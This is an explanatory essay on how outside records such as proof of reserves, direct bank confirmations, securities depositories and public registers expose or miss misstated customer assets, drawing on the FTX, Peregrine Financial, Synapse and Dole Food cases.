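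A market maker may reasonably need some credit from an exchange, but Alameda's limit was $65 billion. Bankman-Fried had claimed that the whole platform held about $15 billion at the end of 2021, a figure that Ray's team did not verify. If that figure was roughly right, Alameda's limit was about four times the platform's total holdings, so it could have withdrawn everything without reaching the limit.

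### The size of the shortfall

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, privately estimated a cash shortfall of $10 billion in March 2022, according to ForkLog. Bankman-Fried testified that he learned of an $8 billion negative balance only in October. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days later.

The new managers put the amount owed to customers at $8.7 billion, including $6.4 billion in ordinary currency and stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the trial judge put losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

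### Nobody compared the records

Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled access to the digital assets of FTX's main businesses. Wang also helped write the software that kept the ledger. The two men could therefore authorize a transfer, make it and determine how it appeared in the books.

Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency address's private key, which is a secret number, can transfer the coins held at that address. FTX's managers used an unsecured group email account as the master login for confidential keys. *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (Ray, 2022) adds that some keys to hundreds of millions of dollars had no effective security controls or encryption. On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, someone made at least $372 million in unauthorized transfers.

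FTX also had no accurate list of its bank accounts or their signatories, so nobody could have fully reconciled its cash. It did not reconcile its coins with the blockchain daily, even though the blockchain is a public record that FTX could read for free and could not alter.

The accounts were little help either. The September 2022 balance sheet for the FTX.com group showed assets of $2.26 billion and liabilities of $0.47 billion, an apparent surplus of about $1.8 billion. It left out customers' crypto deposits, both as assets and as liabilities. Auditors had given opinions on the group's 2021 accounts, but Ray advised the court not to rely on those accounts.

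LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX owned and the CFTC regulated, was an exception. Bankman-Fried and Wang did not control access to its digital assets, and Ray believed it was solvent. It held $303 million of the $564 million in cash that his team could initially identify across the group. LedgerX shows that the same owners could run a company with separate controls, though one subsidiary is not enough to prove that regulation made the difference.

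### Why repayment does not show that FTX held the assets

Many customers have since received more than 100 percent of their claims, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US Appeals Court Upholds Conviction of Disgraced FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried*. But US bankruptcy law fixes a claim's value on the filing date, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000. A customer who had one bitcoin at FTX and received 120 percent of the claim would have got about $20,400, while a bitcoin was worth about $59,000 at the end of November 2026.

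Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that FTX had been short of cash but had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. Some of its investments did become very valuable. White reports in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that a stake in the AI company Anthropic helped substantially to fund the repayments.

The appeals court held that this was irrelevant to whether Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, because the law covers taking money temporarily. According to Parker, FTX defrauded its customers as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it.

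The later gains are also poor evidence about whether FTX kept customers' assets safe, as it had promised to do. FTX could not use a stake in a private company to meet a same-day request for bitcoin. Customers had unknowingly become lenders to a hedge fund, and they would have borne much of the loss if its investments had failed.

### How proof of reserves works

Proof of reserves is the crypto industry's main technical answer to this problem. An exchange publishes evidence of the coins it controls and what it owes customers, so outsiders can compare the two.

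The blockchain shows how many coins are at each address, but anyone can list addresses with large balances, so a list doesn't prove control of the coins. The exchange therefore signs a fresh message with each address's private key. Anyone can check the signature without learning the key, and a valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed the message.

No public record shows what the exchange owes. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (Reddy, 2022) describes an early solution, Maxwell's proof of reserves, which puts each customer's balance into a Merkle tree. A Merkle tree uses a hash function, H, to combine many records into one short code. H turns any data into a code of fixed length, and finding two different inputs with the same code is practically impossible.

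A Merkle sum tree also adds up the balances. For customer i, with account number dᵢ, secret random number rᵢ and balance bᵢ, the exchange computes a leaf consisting of bᵢ and

hᵢ = H(dᵢ, rᵢ, bᵢ).

It then joins the leaves in pairs. Two nodes with codes h₁ and h₂ and balances b₁ and b₂ produce a parent with

h = H(h₁, b₁, h₂, b₂) and b = b₁ + b₂.

The exchange repeats this until one node, the root, remains. Suppose it has four customers:

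| Level | Nodes and their balances in coins |
|---|---|
| Root | Everyone: 20 |
| Middle | Amir and Bella: 7; Carlos and Dewi: 13 |
| Leaves | Amir: 5; Bella: 2; Carlos: 9; Dewi: 4 |

The exchange publishes the root's code and its total, 20 coins. It must then show that it controls addresses holding at least 20 coins.

Carlos can check that the total includes him. The exchange gives him Dewi's code and balance, without her name, and the code and balance of the node for Amir and Bella. Carlos then does the following:

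1. He computes his own leaf from his account number, secret number and balance of 9.
2. He combines it with Dewi's leaf, which gives a node with 9 + 4 = 13 coins.
3. He combines that with the node for Amir and Bella, which gives a root with 13 + 7 = 20 coins.
4. He compares the code and total with the published root.

If the exchange had recorded his balance as 1 instead of 9, his code would not match. Carlos must also check that his root is the same as everyone else's, since an exchange could otherwise show different customers different trees. The method remains practical for large exchanges because each level of the tree has half as many nodes as the one below it. With ten million customers, Carlos needs only 24 other nodes.

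Clients of LBIE and MF Global had no comparable way to check the firms' daily calculations.

### Customers who never check

Suppose the exchange holds only 11 coins and leaves Carlos out of the tree. The total falls to 11 and appears to match the exchange's holdings. Amir, Bella and Dewi can still verify their balances, so only Carlos can discover the omission.

If an exchange leaves out k customers and each has an independent probability p of checking, the chance that at least one notices is

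P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, apply this to an exchange that leaves out 100 of its ten million customers. The chance of detection is about 9.5 percent if one customer in a thousand checks, and 99.4 percent if one in twenty does. These participation rates are assumptions.

In this example, leaving out 100 average customers would hide only 0.001 percent of what the exchange owes. To hide a large gap, it would have to leave out many customers, or a few very rich ones who are perhaps more likely to check. But an exchange can see who logs in, so it could leave out accounts that have been inactive for years, for which p may be close to zero.

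The exchange could also hide a shortfall by inventing a customer with a negative balance. If it holds 12 coins but owes 20, an invented balance of −8 lowers the reported total owed to 12. If the invented leaf is paired with Carlos's, their parent has a balance of 9 − 8 = 1, which looks normal from elsewhere in the tree. Carlos would see the −8 only if he checked.

FTX's ledger had a negative balance of $8 billion for Alameda. If FTX had built a sum tree from that ledger and included this balance, the tree would have understated what FTX owed customers by $8 billion.

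Kim and colleagues propose publishing customers' balances without names, split into standard positive amounts, so that anyone can add them up. A customer with 3.12 bitcoin would appear as three entries of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01. In their test, the file for ten million customers was 5.11 gigabytes, and downloading and checking it took about nine and a half minutes. Publishing balances this way should make negative balances easy to exclude and may encourage more customers to check, though it also discloses more about the exchange's business.

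Other designs use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an exchange prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The exchange can show that every customer balance is positive and that its assets exceed the sum of those balances. The mathematics is much harder for customers to inspect, and a customer whose balance was left out still has to notice the omission.

### Borrowed coins, other debts and shared keys

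A proof of reserves covers only one moment, so an exchange that owes 20 coins and has 12 can borrow 8 on the proof date and return them the next day. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) warns that companies could lend each other coins for this purpose. The method of Kim and colleagues doesn't prevent such loans. If the addresses are public, an analyst may notice coins arriving just before the proof and leaving just after. More frequent proofs on dates that an outsider chooses would make borrowing more expensive.

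The tree contains only customers' balances, so it omits other debts such as the loan. An exchange might hold enough coins to cover every balance and still have pledged those same coins to a bank. FTX's balance sheet had the opposite gap, since it listed some ordinary debts but left out customers' crypto. An outsider needs to see both customers' balances and other debts, and only the exchange may know about a private loan.

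A signature also doesn't show that only the exchange has the key. If FTX and Alameda had each held a copy, both could have signed for the same coins and counted them as their own. Reddy describes a scheme called Provisions with an optional check, in which exchanges compare lists in a protected form to show that they are not using the same assets. This only helps if the other company takes part. Either company could also use its copy of the key to take the coins after the proof. Splitting the key among independent parties can reduce that risk.

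Finally, the blockchain does not record dollars in a bank. For the money that customers wired to Alameda, FTX would have needed the bank to confirm directly both the balance and its owner.

### Exchanges and regulators in 2025 and 2026

Publishing proof of reserves is common but voluntary for most exchanges. Wise (2026), in *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years*, reports that OKX had completed 45 consecutive monthly proofs by July 2026 and that Binance, Bybit and Kraken have published regularly since 2022.

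Crypto.com published its only platform-wide proof of reserves in December 2022, with the accounting firm Mazars. A week later Mazars suspended all its crypto work. In November 2026 Crypto.com still claimed on its website that the two were working on further proofs, and that it fully backed all customers' assets. The exchange now gives continuing reserve figures for only one product, a token backed by bitcoin. The 2022 report was not an audit, and it did not establish that the coins were free of other claims.

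Because the reports are missing, a customer in late 2026 has no current platform-wide evidence to compare with the exchange's claim, though the gap does not show that any coins are missing. A customer could treat an exchange's decision to stop publishing as a warning, but he would protect himself only by moving his coins elsewhere.

Regulators have generally not accepted proof-of-reserves reports as a substitute for custody rules. The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, warned investors in March 2023 that they are not audits. The European Union's crypto rules, which have covered exchanges since December 2024, require firms to keep customers' crypto separate from their own but do not require a Merkle tree. The SEC's October 2026 proposal for advisers uses one part of the method, disclosing addresses to clients, but does not rely on it alone.

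## Reading bank balances directly: the rules made after Peregrine Financial

Anyone can look up an exchange's coins on a blockchain, but the balance of a dollar account is in the bank's private records. Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, kept customers' money at U.S. Bank, an independent bank. In July 2012 Peregrine told its regulator that it held more than $220 million for customers when it held about $5.1 million, according to a complaint announced by the CFTC (2012). U.S. Bank's record was correct, but Peregrine's owner, Russell Wasendorf, hid the shortfall by keeping that record from everyone else.

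### The post office box

Wasendorf had the bank's statements delivered to him alone. *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud* (Fox, 2012) quotes his confession, in which he wrote that he forged a replacement within a few hours of receiving each statement and gave it to the accounting department. The staff therefore reconciled Peregrine's ledger with forged statements. According to Investment Executive, he admitted in a plea agreement that he left his secret withdrawals off the forgeries and inflated the balances.

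The National Futures Association (NFA), the futures industry's self-regulatory body, audited Peregrine and wrote to the bank to confirm the balances. Peterson (2014) explains in *Peregrine Financial Group* that Wasendorf had rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and put its address on the forged statements in place of the bank's. When the NFA's requests arrived there, he filled them in with false balances, forged a signature and mailed them back.

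Daniel Roth, the NFA's president, told the Senate that banks often use post office boxes for such requests, so the address did not look odd (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, 2012). Wasendorf also forged deposit tickets, cashier's checks and printouts of online balances.

Wasendorf could not alter the bank's record, and the NFA compared the replies with Peregrine's reports. The check failed because the NFA sent its requests to an address taken from a letter that supposedly came from U.S. Bank but was another forgery. Direct confirmation works only if the party relying on it finds the record-keeper's address without the reporter's help.

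The exact length of the fraud is unclear. Wasendorf confessed to almost 20 years of forgery, but Peterson dates the systematic forgery to 2006, and the CFTC's first complaint went back only to February 2010. According to Fox, a client complained to the NFA and the CFTC in 2004 about misuse of customers' money, and in 2009 an anonymous tipster urged the NFA to check Peregrine's bank information. If the NFA had checked by sending another letter to the same post office box, it would have received another forged reply.

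### The auditor's envelope

Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, worked alone and made much the same mistake as the NFA. The CFTC (2013) found that she let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and choose the recipient. She then mailed it in the envelope they gave her, and it went to Wasendorf's box. Peregrine's 2011 accounts overstated its assets by more than $215 million.

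The CFTC also found that she lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker and had not noticed that Wasendorf alone controlled both the customer account and the reporting on it, duties that should be kept separate. She settled the charges, accepted a permanent bar from practicing before the agency and gave up her right to payment for the 2011 audit.

A more capable auditor would probably have questioned Wasendorf's control of the account. But he used the same box to fool the NFA in at least two audits, and the NFA had far more resources than a sole practitioner. The NFA (2013) reports that it later commissioned an independent review of its work and accepted all 21 recommendations.

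### How electronic confirmation ended the fraud

In 2012 the NFA began to replace mailed requests with Confirmation.com, a web service that checks who is answering for the bank. The service needed the broker's permission before it could query the bank. Fox, who founded the company behind it, said Wasendorf had resisted for months. Roth described a shorter delay. He said the NFA raised the change during an examination that began in mid-June and sent Wasendorf the authorization about a week before he signed it. Each had some reason to prefer his version, since Fox was selling the service and a delay of months would have embarrassed the NFA.

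Wasendorf signed on Sunday, 8 July, and attempted suicide the next day. The NFA sent Peregrine's staff to the bank and had the manager join a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million and that the balances in the 2010 and 2011 confirmations had been inflated too. Electronic replies began arriving within 24 hours of the authorization, according to Fox, and put the balance at the end of 2011 at about $6 million. The forged statement for that date had shown about $220 million, so the reconciliation difference was

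D = $220 million − $6 million = $214 million.

The NFA froze Peregrine's accounts that Monday, and the firm filed for bankruptcy on Tuesday. A court later sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

Peregrine's customers did worse than MF Global's, who eventually got all their money back. By mid-2014, Peregrine's customers on US exchanges had recovered only 37 percent of an estimated $372 million, according to Peterson.

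U.S. Bank kept an accurate record, but in 2013 the CFTC sued it for unlawfully holding and using customers' funds. Peterson lists $44.5 million in disputed loans and payments, including $5 million for Wasendorf's restaurant company and $2.5 million towards his divorce settlement. If the allegations were right, the bank could have blocked some of the theft as well as recorded it.

### Daily reports from the banks

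In July 2012 a committee of futures self-regulators agreed to start confirming every broker's customer bank accounts electronically, according to CME Group, which runs futures exchanges and supervises many brokers. The self-regulators and the CFTC then made direct confirmation routine. The system works as follows:

1. Before a broker deposits customers' money, the bank signs an acknowledgment letter. It agrees that the money belongs to the customers and that it cannot use the money to cover the broker's debts. The broker authorizes the bank in the same letter to answer regulators directly, without asking the broker again.
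2. The broker instructs the bank to report the account's balance every day to the NFA or CME Group. According to FindKnowDo's *NFA Notice to Members*, a bank that does not comply cannot hold customers' money.
3. The broker sends in its own daily calculation of what it owes customers and what it holds for them. The deadline is noon on the next business day.
4. A computer program compares the two sets of balances and alerts staff if a difference exceeds a set threshold. The staff ask the broker for an explanation and record the outcome.

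Banks began sending the daily reports in February 2013 through a company that collected them, according to National Law Review. The self-regulators later extended the requirement to clearing houses and to brokers that hold money for other brokers.

Deposits in transit can explain some differences, and the bank's next report will show whether they arrived. Peregrine's gap of more than $200 million would have set off an alert on the first day.

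The acknowledgment letter also removes a weakness that electronic confirmation still had in 2012, when Wasendorf could delay the check by withholding his permission. A broker now has to give that permission before the account can hold customers' money.

The daily comparison exposes a shortfall but does not block the withdrawal that causes it. A broker can empty an account in the afternoon, and the regulators may not find out until the next day. The NFA adopted a partial remedy in May 2012, after the collapse of MF Global. If a broker withdraws 25 percent or more of its surplus in the customer accounts in one day for its own purposes, a senior finance officer, who still works for the broker, must approve the withdrawal and notify the regulator immediately.

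### Why the CFTC gave up read-only access

The CFTC's 2013 rules also let its own staff look at the accounts. A broker could use only banks that agreed to give the staff read-only electronic access to balances and transactions. The agency expected to use this access rarely, when it could not get the information from the daily reports or by asking the bank.

The CFTC abolished the access requirement in *Investment of Customer Funds by Futures Commission Merchants and Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (CFTC, 2025), which took effect on 21 February 2025. Its staff had never needed to use the access in more than ten years, yet they had to keep current passwords for thousands of accounts, store physical security devices for some of them, and learn the banks' various systems. In March 2023 brokers had over 3,600 active accounts at about 200 institutions. Some foreign banks could not provide access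 and offered to email statements instead.

The agency's *Fact Sheet and Q&A* (2024) also mentions a potential cybersecurity risk. Brokers held $511 billion of customers' money in August 2024, so a store of passwords to the accounts holding it would be an obvious target, even if nobody could use the passwords to move money.

Only two organizations commented on this part of the proposal, and both supported it. One was the NFA, which said read-only access added no meaningful protection beyond the daily comparison. The NFA helps run that comparison, so it was not neutral, but the access went unused for ten years, which is fairly strong evidence for its view.

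The CFTC kept the rules that let its staff examine an account at any reasonable time and require the bank to answer staff questions promptly and directly. The main loss is that the agency now relies primarily on a program run by the bodies it oversees. It could test that program by asking banks for the balances of a few randomly chosen accounts, which would take much less work than maintaining thousands of passwords.

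### Synapse and the missing list of owners

A bank's report covers the total in an account. In an omnibus account, which pools many clients' money, the intermediary may be the only one who knows how much belongs to each client.

Synapse Financial Technologies, an intermediary of this kind, connected financial apps with banks and kept ledgers of users' money. According to Cravath (2024), the law firm of Synapse's bankruptcy trustee, Jelena McWilliams, Synapse opened bank accounts for about 100 app companies and their users from 2014, and began developing a cash management program with a brokerage subsidiary in 2020. Synapse went bankrupt in April 2024. Around 85,000 customers of one app, Yotta, reported that they could not access their money, according to Banking Dive.

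In June 2024 McWilliams estimated that users were owed $265 million and the banks held $180 million for them, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Synapse bankruptcy trustee says $85 million of customer savings is missing*. She later put the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. The shortfall seems to have existed before the bankruptcy, but she never had the resources to establish its cause or exact size, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

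The problem was mainly in the pooled accounts, which banks call "for benefit of" accounts. In July 2024 McWilliams knew of no reported shortfall in the other main type, ordinary demand deposit accounts. This suggests that pooling made the records harder to reconcile, though the pooled accounts were also part of a more complicated business.

By January 2025 the banks had returned over $192 million, or 87 percent of the $219 million they reportedly held in May 2024, according to Cravath (2025). That percentage overstates how much users recovered because it excludes the missing money. If the shortfall was $65 million to $95 million, users owned $284 million to $314 million according to the ledger, and they had received only about 61 to 68 percent of it.

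Evolve, one of the four banks, accused Synapse of keeping inconsistent records, and the other three accused Evolve of withholding its own records. The court dismissed the bankruptcy case in late 2025 and allowed McWilliams to destroy the remaining data to protect users' privacy, according to American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims*.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where users' money was or to ensure that its records matched the banks'. It imposed a penalty of $1, which made users eligible for compensation from a fund for victims. The CFPB then allocated $46,248,291 to them, according to Fintech Business Weekly. That would cover between about half and 71 percent of the shortfall, depending on which end of the estimated range is right.

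### A second record of each owner's share

Suppose a bank holds $1,200 in a pooled account, and the app's ledger assigns $500 to Farah, $400 to Goran and $300 to Hana. The bank can confirm the $1,200. But if the app wrongly assigns $300 to Farah and $500 to Hana, the total is still $1,200 and the bank sees nothing wrong.

The bank could keep its own record of each user's share, but it would need to know about every payment inside the app. If Farah sends Goran $100, the pooled balance doesn't change. The app could send the bank a copy of its ledger each night. The copy would survive if the app failed, but it would contain any errors in the original. To catch those errors, the bank would have to send Farah her balance directly, and she would have to check it.

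Futures customers have a similar problem, because the daily bank reports do not show each customer's share of a broker's pooled account. Peregrine's bankruptcy trustee asked customers to submit claims and received three times as many as expected.

In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, proposed a rule for pooled accounts in *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024) so that it could pay insured depositors quickly if a bank failed. Banks would have to keep records of each owner and balance and reconcile them daily, according to RegAlert's *FDIC Extends Comment Period for Proposed Rule on Custodial Deposit Accounts* (2024). An intermediary could still keep the records if the bank had "direct, continuous, and unrestricted access" to them.

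Daily reconciliation would probably have exposed Synapse's shortfall much earlier, while somebody could still trace the transactions behind it. It would not have shown whether the ledger divided the money correctly, because even a bank with access to the intermediary's ledger has only that one record of each share. The law firm Sidley argued in *FDIC Proposes Significant Obligations in Connection with Custodial Accounts* (2024) that the FDIC had dramatically underestimated the burden of compliance, much of which would probably fall on the apps.

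In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew several other proposals but did not say what it would do with this one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). The agency appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the rule since. PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026) describes a separate FDIC proposal, from November 2026, on how banks can pay financial technology companies for running certain deposit programs.

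## Central securities depositories and public registers as outside records of ownership

Most US investors hold their shares through a broker's pooled account, much as Synapse's users held their cash. With shares, however, a central securities depository outside the broker records how many the broker has. The depository keeps the top-level electronic record of who holds a security. In the United States, it is the Depository Trust Company (DTC). The SEC never requested DTC's record of Madoff's account.

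### How a depository works

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps each company's shares in a single pool and has accounts for more than 800 member banks and brokers. When one member sells to another, DTC makes a book entry that subtracts the shares from the seller's account and adds them to the buyer's. No certificate moves. The company's own shareholder register, usually kept by a firm called a transfer agent, doesn't change because it lists all the pooled shares under the name of DTC's nominee, Cede & Co. According to DTC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), DTC holds an estimated 90 percent or more of the corporate and municipal securities issued to the US public.

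Suppose a company has issued 1,000,000 shares. The transfer agent lists 100,000 under their owners' names and 900,000 under Cede & Co. If aᵢ is the balance in member i's account, then

Σ aᵢ = 900,000.

European Union law requires depositories to make this comparison at least daily, under *Article 37 Integrity of the issue*. In the US, transfer agents that hold shares electronically for DTC must confirm their balances to it every day.

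If a DTC employee credited a broker with 10,000 shares that did not exist, the accounts would add up to 910,000 and the comparison would fail. If the employee moved 10,000 shares from one broker to another, the total would still be 900,000, and only the broker that lost them could notice. DTC's rules therefore require members to compare their own books with its statements every day and report any discrepancy immediately. This daily check matters because DTC's staff can make manual, usually one-sided entries to balance accounts, according to *Settlement Web*, a guide from DTC's parent company, DTCC.

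The comparison also can't show whether the company was entitled to issue the shares. If its directors improperly issue 50,000 more and the transfer agent registers them, both totals rise by the same amount.

### Following one sale

Priya sells 100 shares through her broker, Alder. Tomas buys them through his broker, Birch. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) is a clearing house with the same parent company as DTC. Its *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026) explains most of what follows.

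1. The exchange matches the two orders and sends the trade to NSCC.
2. NSCC records the trade, reports it to both brokers and takes a position between them. Alder now owes the shares to NSCC, and NSCC owes them to Birch.
3. NSCC offsets each broker's purchases against its sales. If Alder's clients sold 5,000 of the company's shares that day and bought 4,200, Alder has to deliver only 800.
4. On the next business day, DTC moves the 800 shares from Alder's account to NSCC's, and from there to the brokers that are owed shares.
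5. Alder takes 100 shares off Priya's account in its own books, and Birch adds 100 to Tomas's.

| Record | Who keeps it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The trade | NSCC | NSCC, using the exchange's data |
| Each broker's total | DTC | DTC, usually on instructions from the broker or NSCC |
| Priya's and Tomas's holdings | Their brokers | Each broker alone |
| The company's register | The transfer agent | The transfer agent, on instructions from the registered holder |

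Alder can't increase its own balance at DTC, and DTC normally refuses to transfer shares that Alder doesn't have. But Alder can order DTC to deliver shares to another member without payment, and DTC treats Alder as the owner of everything in Alder's account. If Alder gave away Priya's shares this way, DTC would carry out the order and record the transfer accurately.

### The paperwork crisis

Until the late 1960s, US brokers settled trades by delivering paper certificates. As many as 100 people could handle a certificate in one transaction, according to *Securities Depositories Go Way Back* (1999), a history of DTC. Average daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 3 million shares in 1960 to 12 million in 1970, and the SEC (1971) found that brokers' back offices could not keep up.

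The New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971) shows the scale of the backlog. From 12 June 1968 the markets closed one day a week so that clerks could catch up, but at the end of the year brokers still had $4.13 billion of overdue deliveries. In 1969 and 1970, 129 of the exchange's member firms closed, merged into other firms or were taken over. Paperwork was partly to blame, but trading and share prices also fell sharply in 1970, just after many firms had spent heavily on staff and computers.

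The exchange opened a Central Certificate Service on 21 June 1968, starting with four companies' shares. Brokers deposited certificates in its vault, and a computer recorded transfers between brokers. The service held 464 million shares by the end of 1969, and DTC took over its operations in May 1973. DTC still handled many paper certificates, and its managers estimated the day's work by weighing them, at 64 to the pound.

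Judging by the exchange's chronology, the depository system did little at first to relieve the paperwork crisis, although the Delaware judge Laster (2015), in *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc*, wrote that it solved the crisis. Operating difficulties held the service back until August 1969, yet overdue deliveries had fallen to $1.84 billion by the end of that year, mostly because of shorter trading hours, stricter rules and more staff. The depository's main contribution came later, when it allowed trading volumes that would have been impossible with paper. By 2014 the exchange was trading about a billion shares a day.

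### Member firms and their clients

DTC records how many shares each member has, but not which clients they belong to. A member can ask DTC to set clients' shares apart, but DTC still records the member as the owner and leaves the list of clients to the member. Some clients are intermediaries with clients of their own, an arrangement called tiered holding, so there may be several more layers between the member and the person who paid for the shares.

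Investors can lose legal rights under tiered holding even when every intermediary is honest. In 2013 five investment and pension funds objected to the price in a buyout of the computer company Dell and asked a court to value their 922,975 shares. Delaware law required the registered holder to keep the shares continuously until the buyout closed. DTC took the funds' shares out of its pool and obtained paper certificates for them in Cede & Co.'s name. The funds' custodian banks then had the certificates reissued in the names of their own nominees, as their internal policies required.

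The funds owned the shares throughout and had no part in these changes. But Laster ruled that they had lost their right to a valuation because the name on the company's register had changed. He would have preferred to treat DTC's member banks as the registered holders, since their ownership had not changed, but earlier decisions prevented him.

### Dole Food and the extra 12 million shares

Dole Food, a fruit and vegetable company, went private on 1 November 2013 at $13.50 a share. Shareholders sued, and the defendants agreed to pay a further $2.74 a share plus interest. Laster (2017), in *In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, describes what happened when the administrator of the settlement invited claims. The settlement covered 36,793,758 shares, but people submitted apparently valid claims for 49,164,415. The difference was

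49,164,415 − 36,793,758 = 12,370,657 shares,

about a third of the number that qualified.

This could happen without anyone lying, because trades then took three business days to settle and more than 32 million Dole shares changed hands in the last three days. DTC's record for the evening of 1 November still credited many of those shares to the sellers' brokers. A seller's broker could cite that record and the buyer could cite a statement from his own broker, so both had evidence for the same shares.

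Short selling also produced duplicate claims. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Suppose Alder lends 100 of Priya's shares to a short seller, who sells them to Tomas. Tomas now owns 100 shares, but Priya's statement may still show 100. Her agreement may allow Alder to lend the shares without telling her. Traders had sold about 2.9 million Dole shares short by 31 October.

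The administrator tried to find the duplicates by comparing the largest claims with DTC's list of its members' holdings. This reduced the discrepancy by only 48,758 shares. It then wrote to 127 DTC members, 18 of which replied, and to the 78 largest electronic claimants, 17 of which replied. Fully explaining the discrepancy would have required records from more than 800 banks and brokers, and perhaps from their clients.

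Dividing the money among all the claimants would have sent about 25 percent of it to people not entitled to it. Laster instead ordered payment through DTC, for a basic fee of $2,250. DTC would pay its members according to its own record, and the members would have to work out which clients to pay. This kept the total correct, but a client whose broker made a mistake might never find out.

Most US trades now settle in one business day. Under that rule in 2013, only the trades of 1 November would have been unsettled, but those trades covered 18.2 million shares, more than half of the three-day total. Faster settlement also does not solve the problem of lent shares.

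An investor who wants an outside record in her own name can ask for direct registration, which puts her on the transfer agent's list. A broker can't lend or sell those shares without first getting them transferred back to its account. But she may have to wait for the same transfer when she wants to sell.

### Registers that confer rights and registers that file documents

An entry in a DTC member's account creates the member's interest in the shares. Some public registers work similarly, while others only store what people send them.

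Land registers include both types. Suppose someone poses as Ines, forges her signature and sells her house in England to Jonas, who suspects nothing. When HM Land Registry enters Jonas as the owner, he acquires legal title despite the forgery. Ines can ask for the register to be corrected, but the law gives Jonas some protection if he is living in the house. Whichever of them loses can normally claim compensation from the registry, unless their own fraud or carelessness caused the loss.

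In most of the United States, a county office files deeds without deciding whether they are valid. A forged deed doesn't transfer ownership, so if someone forges Ines's signature and sells her house to Jonas, Ines still owns the house and Jonas has lost his money, unless he bought insurance against defects in the title. Neither of them controls the county's record, but it proves only that somebody filed a document.

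The English system makes an entry much more useful to a buyer, but it also makes a false entry more harmful, so the registry has to check more carefully. It has a financial reason to do so because, like a European depositary, it may have to pay compensation for its mistakes.

Registers of secured loans mostly hold notices. If a US company borrows against its machinery, the lender files a short notice with a state office to warn other lenders. The office doesn't check that the loan exists, but filings can still affect the lender's rights. When General Motors (GM) repaid a debt of about $300 million in 2008, lawyers preparing the paperwork mistakenly included JPMorgan's notice for a separate $1.5 billion loan. Nobody at either company or its law firms caught the error, and GM filed a document ending that notice too. In 2015 a US appeals court held that the filing was effective because JPMorgan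 had approved the document, even though it never meant to give up its security.

### False entries in company registers

A British company comes into existence when Companies House, the government registry, registers it. But a listing at Companies House doesn't make someone a shareholder. The company keeps the legal register of its shareholders and reports changes to Companies House, usually once a year.

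For most of its history, Companies House accepted information from companies with very little checking. In 2013 Kevin Brewer, a businessman, registered a company and named Vince Cable, the minister then responsible for the registry, as a director without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to expose the lack of checks. In 2018 he became the first person convicted of putting false information on the register, and had to pay more than £12,000 in fines and costs.

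The company could not alter Companies House's files, and anyone could read them, but the entry was false from the start because the person who filed it had made it up. A lender who checked Brewer's account of his company against the public register would have found that the two matched.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registry the power, since March 2024, to question and reject suspicious information. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors on 18 November 2025. The rules also cover people who control a company, for example by owning more than a quarter of its shares. Directors and controllers can verify their identity online with a document such as a passport, or through an authorized accountant or lawyer. Existing directors had to verify theirs during a transition year, as their companies' annual filings came due. The government expected the checks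 to cover six to seven million people.

That year ended only in November 2026, so it is too early to judge how much the checks have reduced fraud. They should make it much harder to repeat what Brewer did, because Cable would have had to verify his own identity. They are less effective against a real person who is paid to act as director on someone else's orders. They also don't establish that a company's accounts are true, so a verified director can still report assets that don't exist, although investigators should find it easier to identify him afterwards.

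### Who may look

An outside record protects only people who can see it, or who can rely on someone else to look. Anyone can search Companies House's records for free, so a supplier, a journalist or a rival can notice a false entry. But open registers also help criminals. An impostor who wants to sell someone else's house can look up the owner's name in a land register and forge it.

Privacy is another objection. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the public, because it intruded too far on the owners' private lives. A 2024 EU law still lets people with a legitimate interest search these registers, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. The compromise seems reasonable, but it slows access and excludes people who don't yet have a specific reason to look.

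DTC shows each member its own balances. A company can also get a list of the members that hold its shares. Laster says this takes only a visit to DTC's website or a telephone call. An investor has no right to see her broker's account at DTC. There is a good reason for this restriction, since the balances would reveal what the broker's other clients own and perhaps what they are about to trade. But it leaves the investor dependent on the broker's statement, or on a regulator that may not ask for the balances.

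The US register of companies' real owners is open mainly to government agencies, and to banks in limited circumstances. This protects privacy better than a public register, but outsiders can't tell whether the entries are accurate or whether anyone examines them. The register also became much less useful in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

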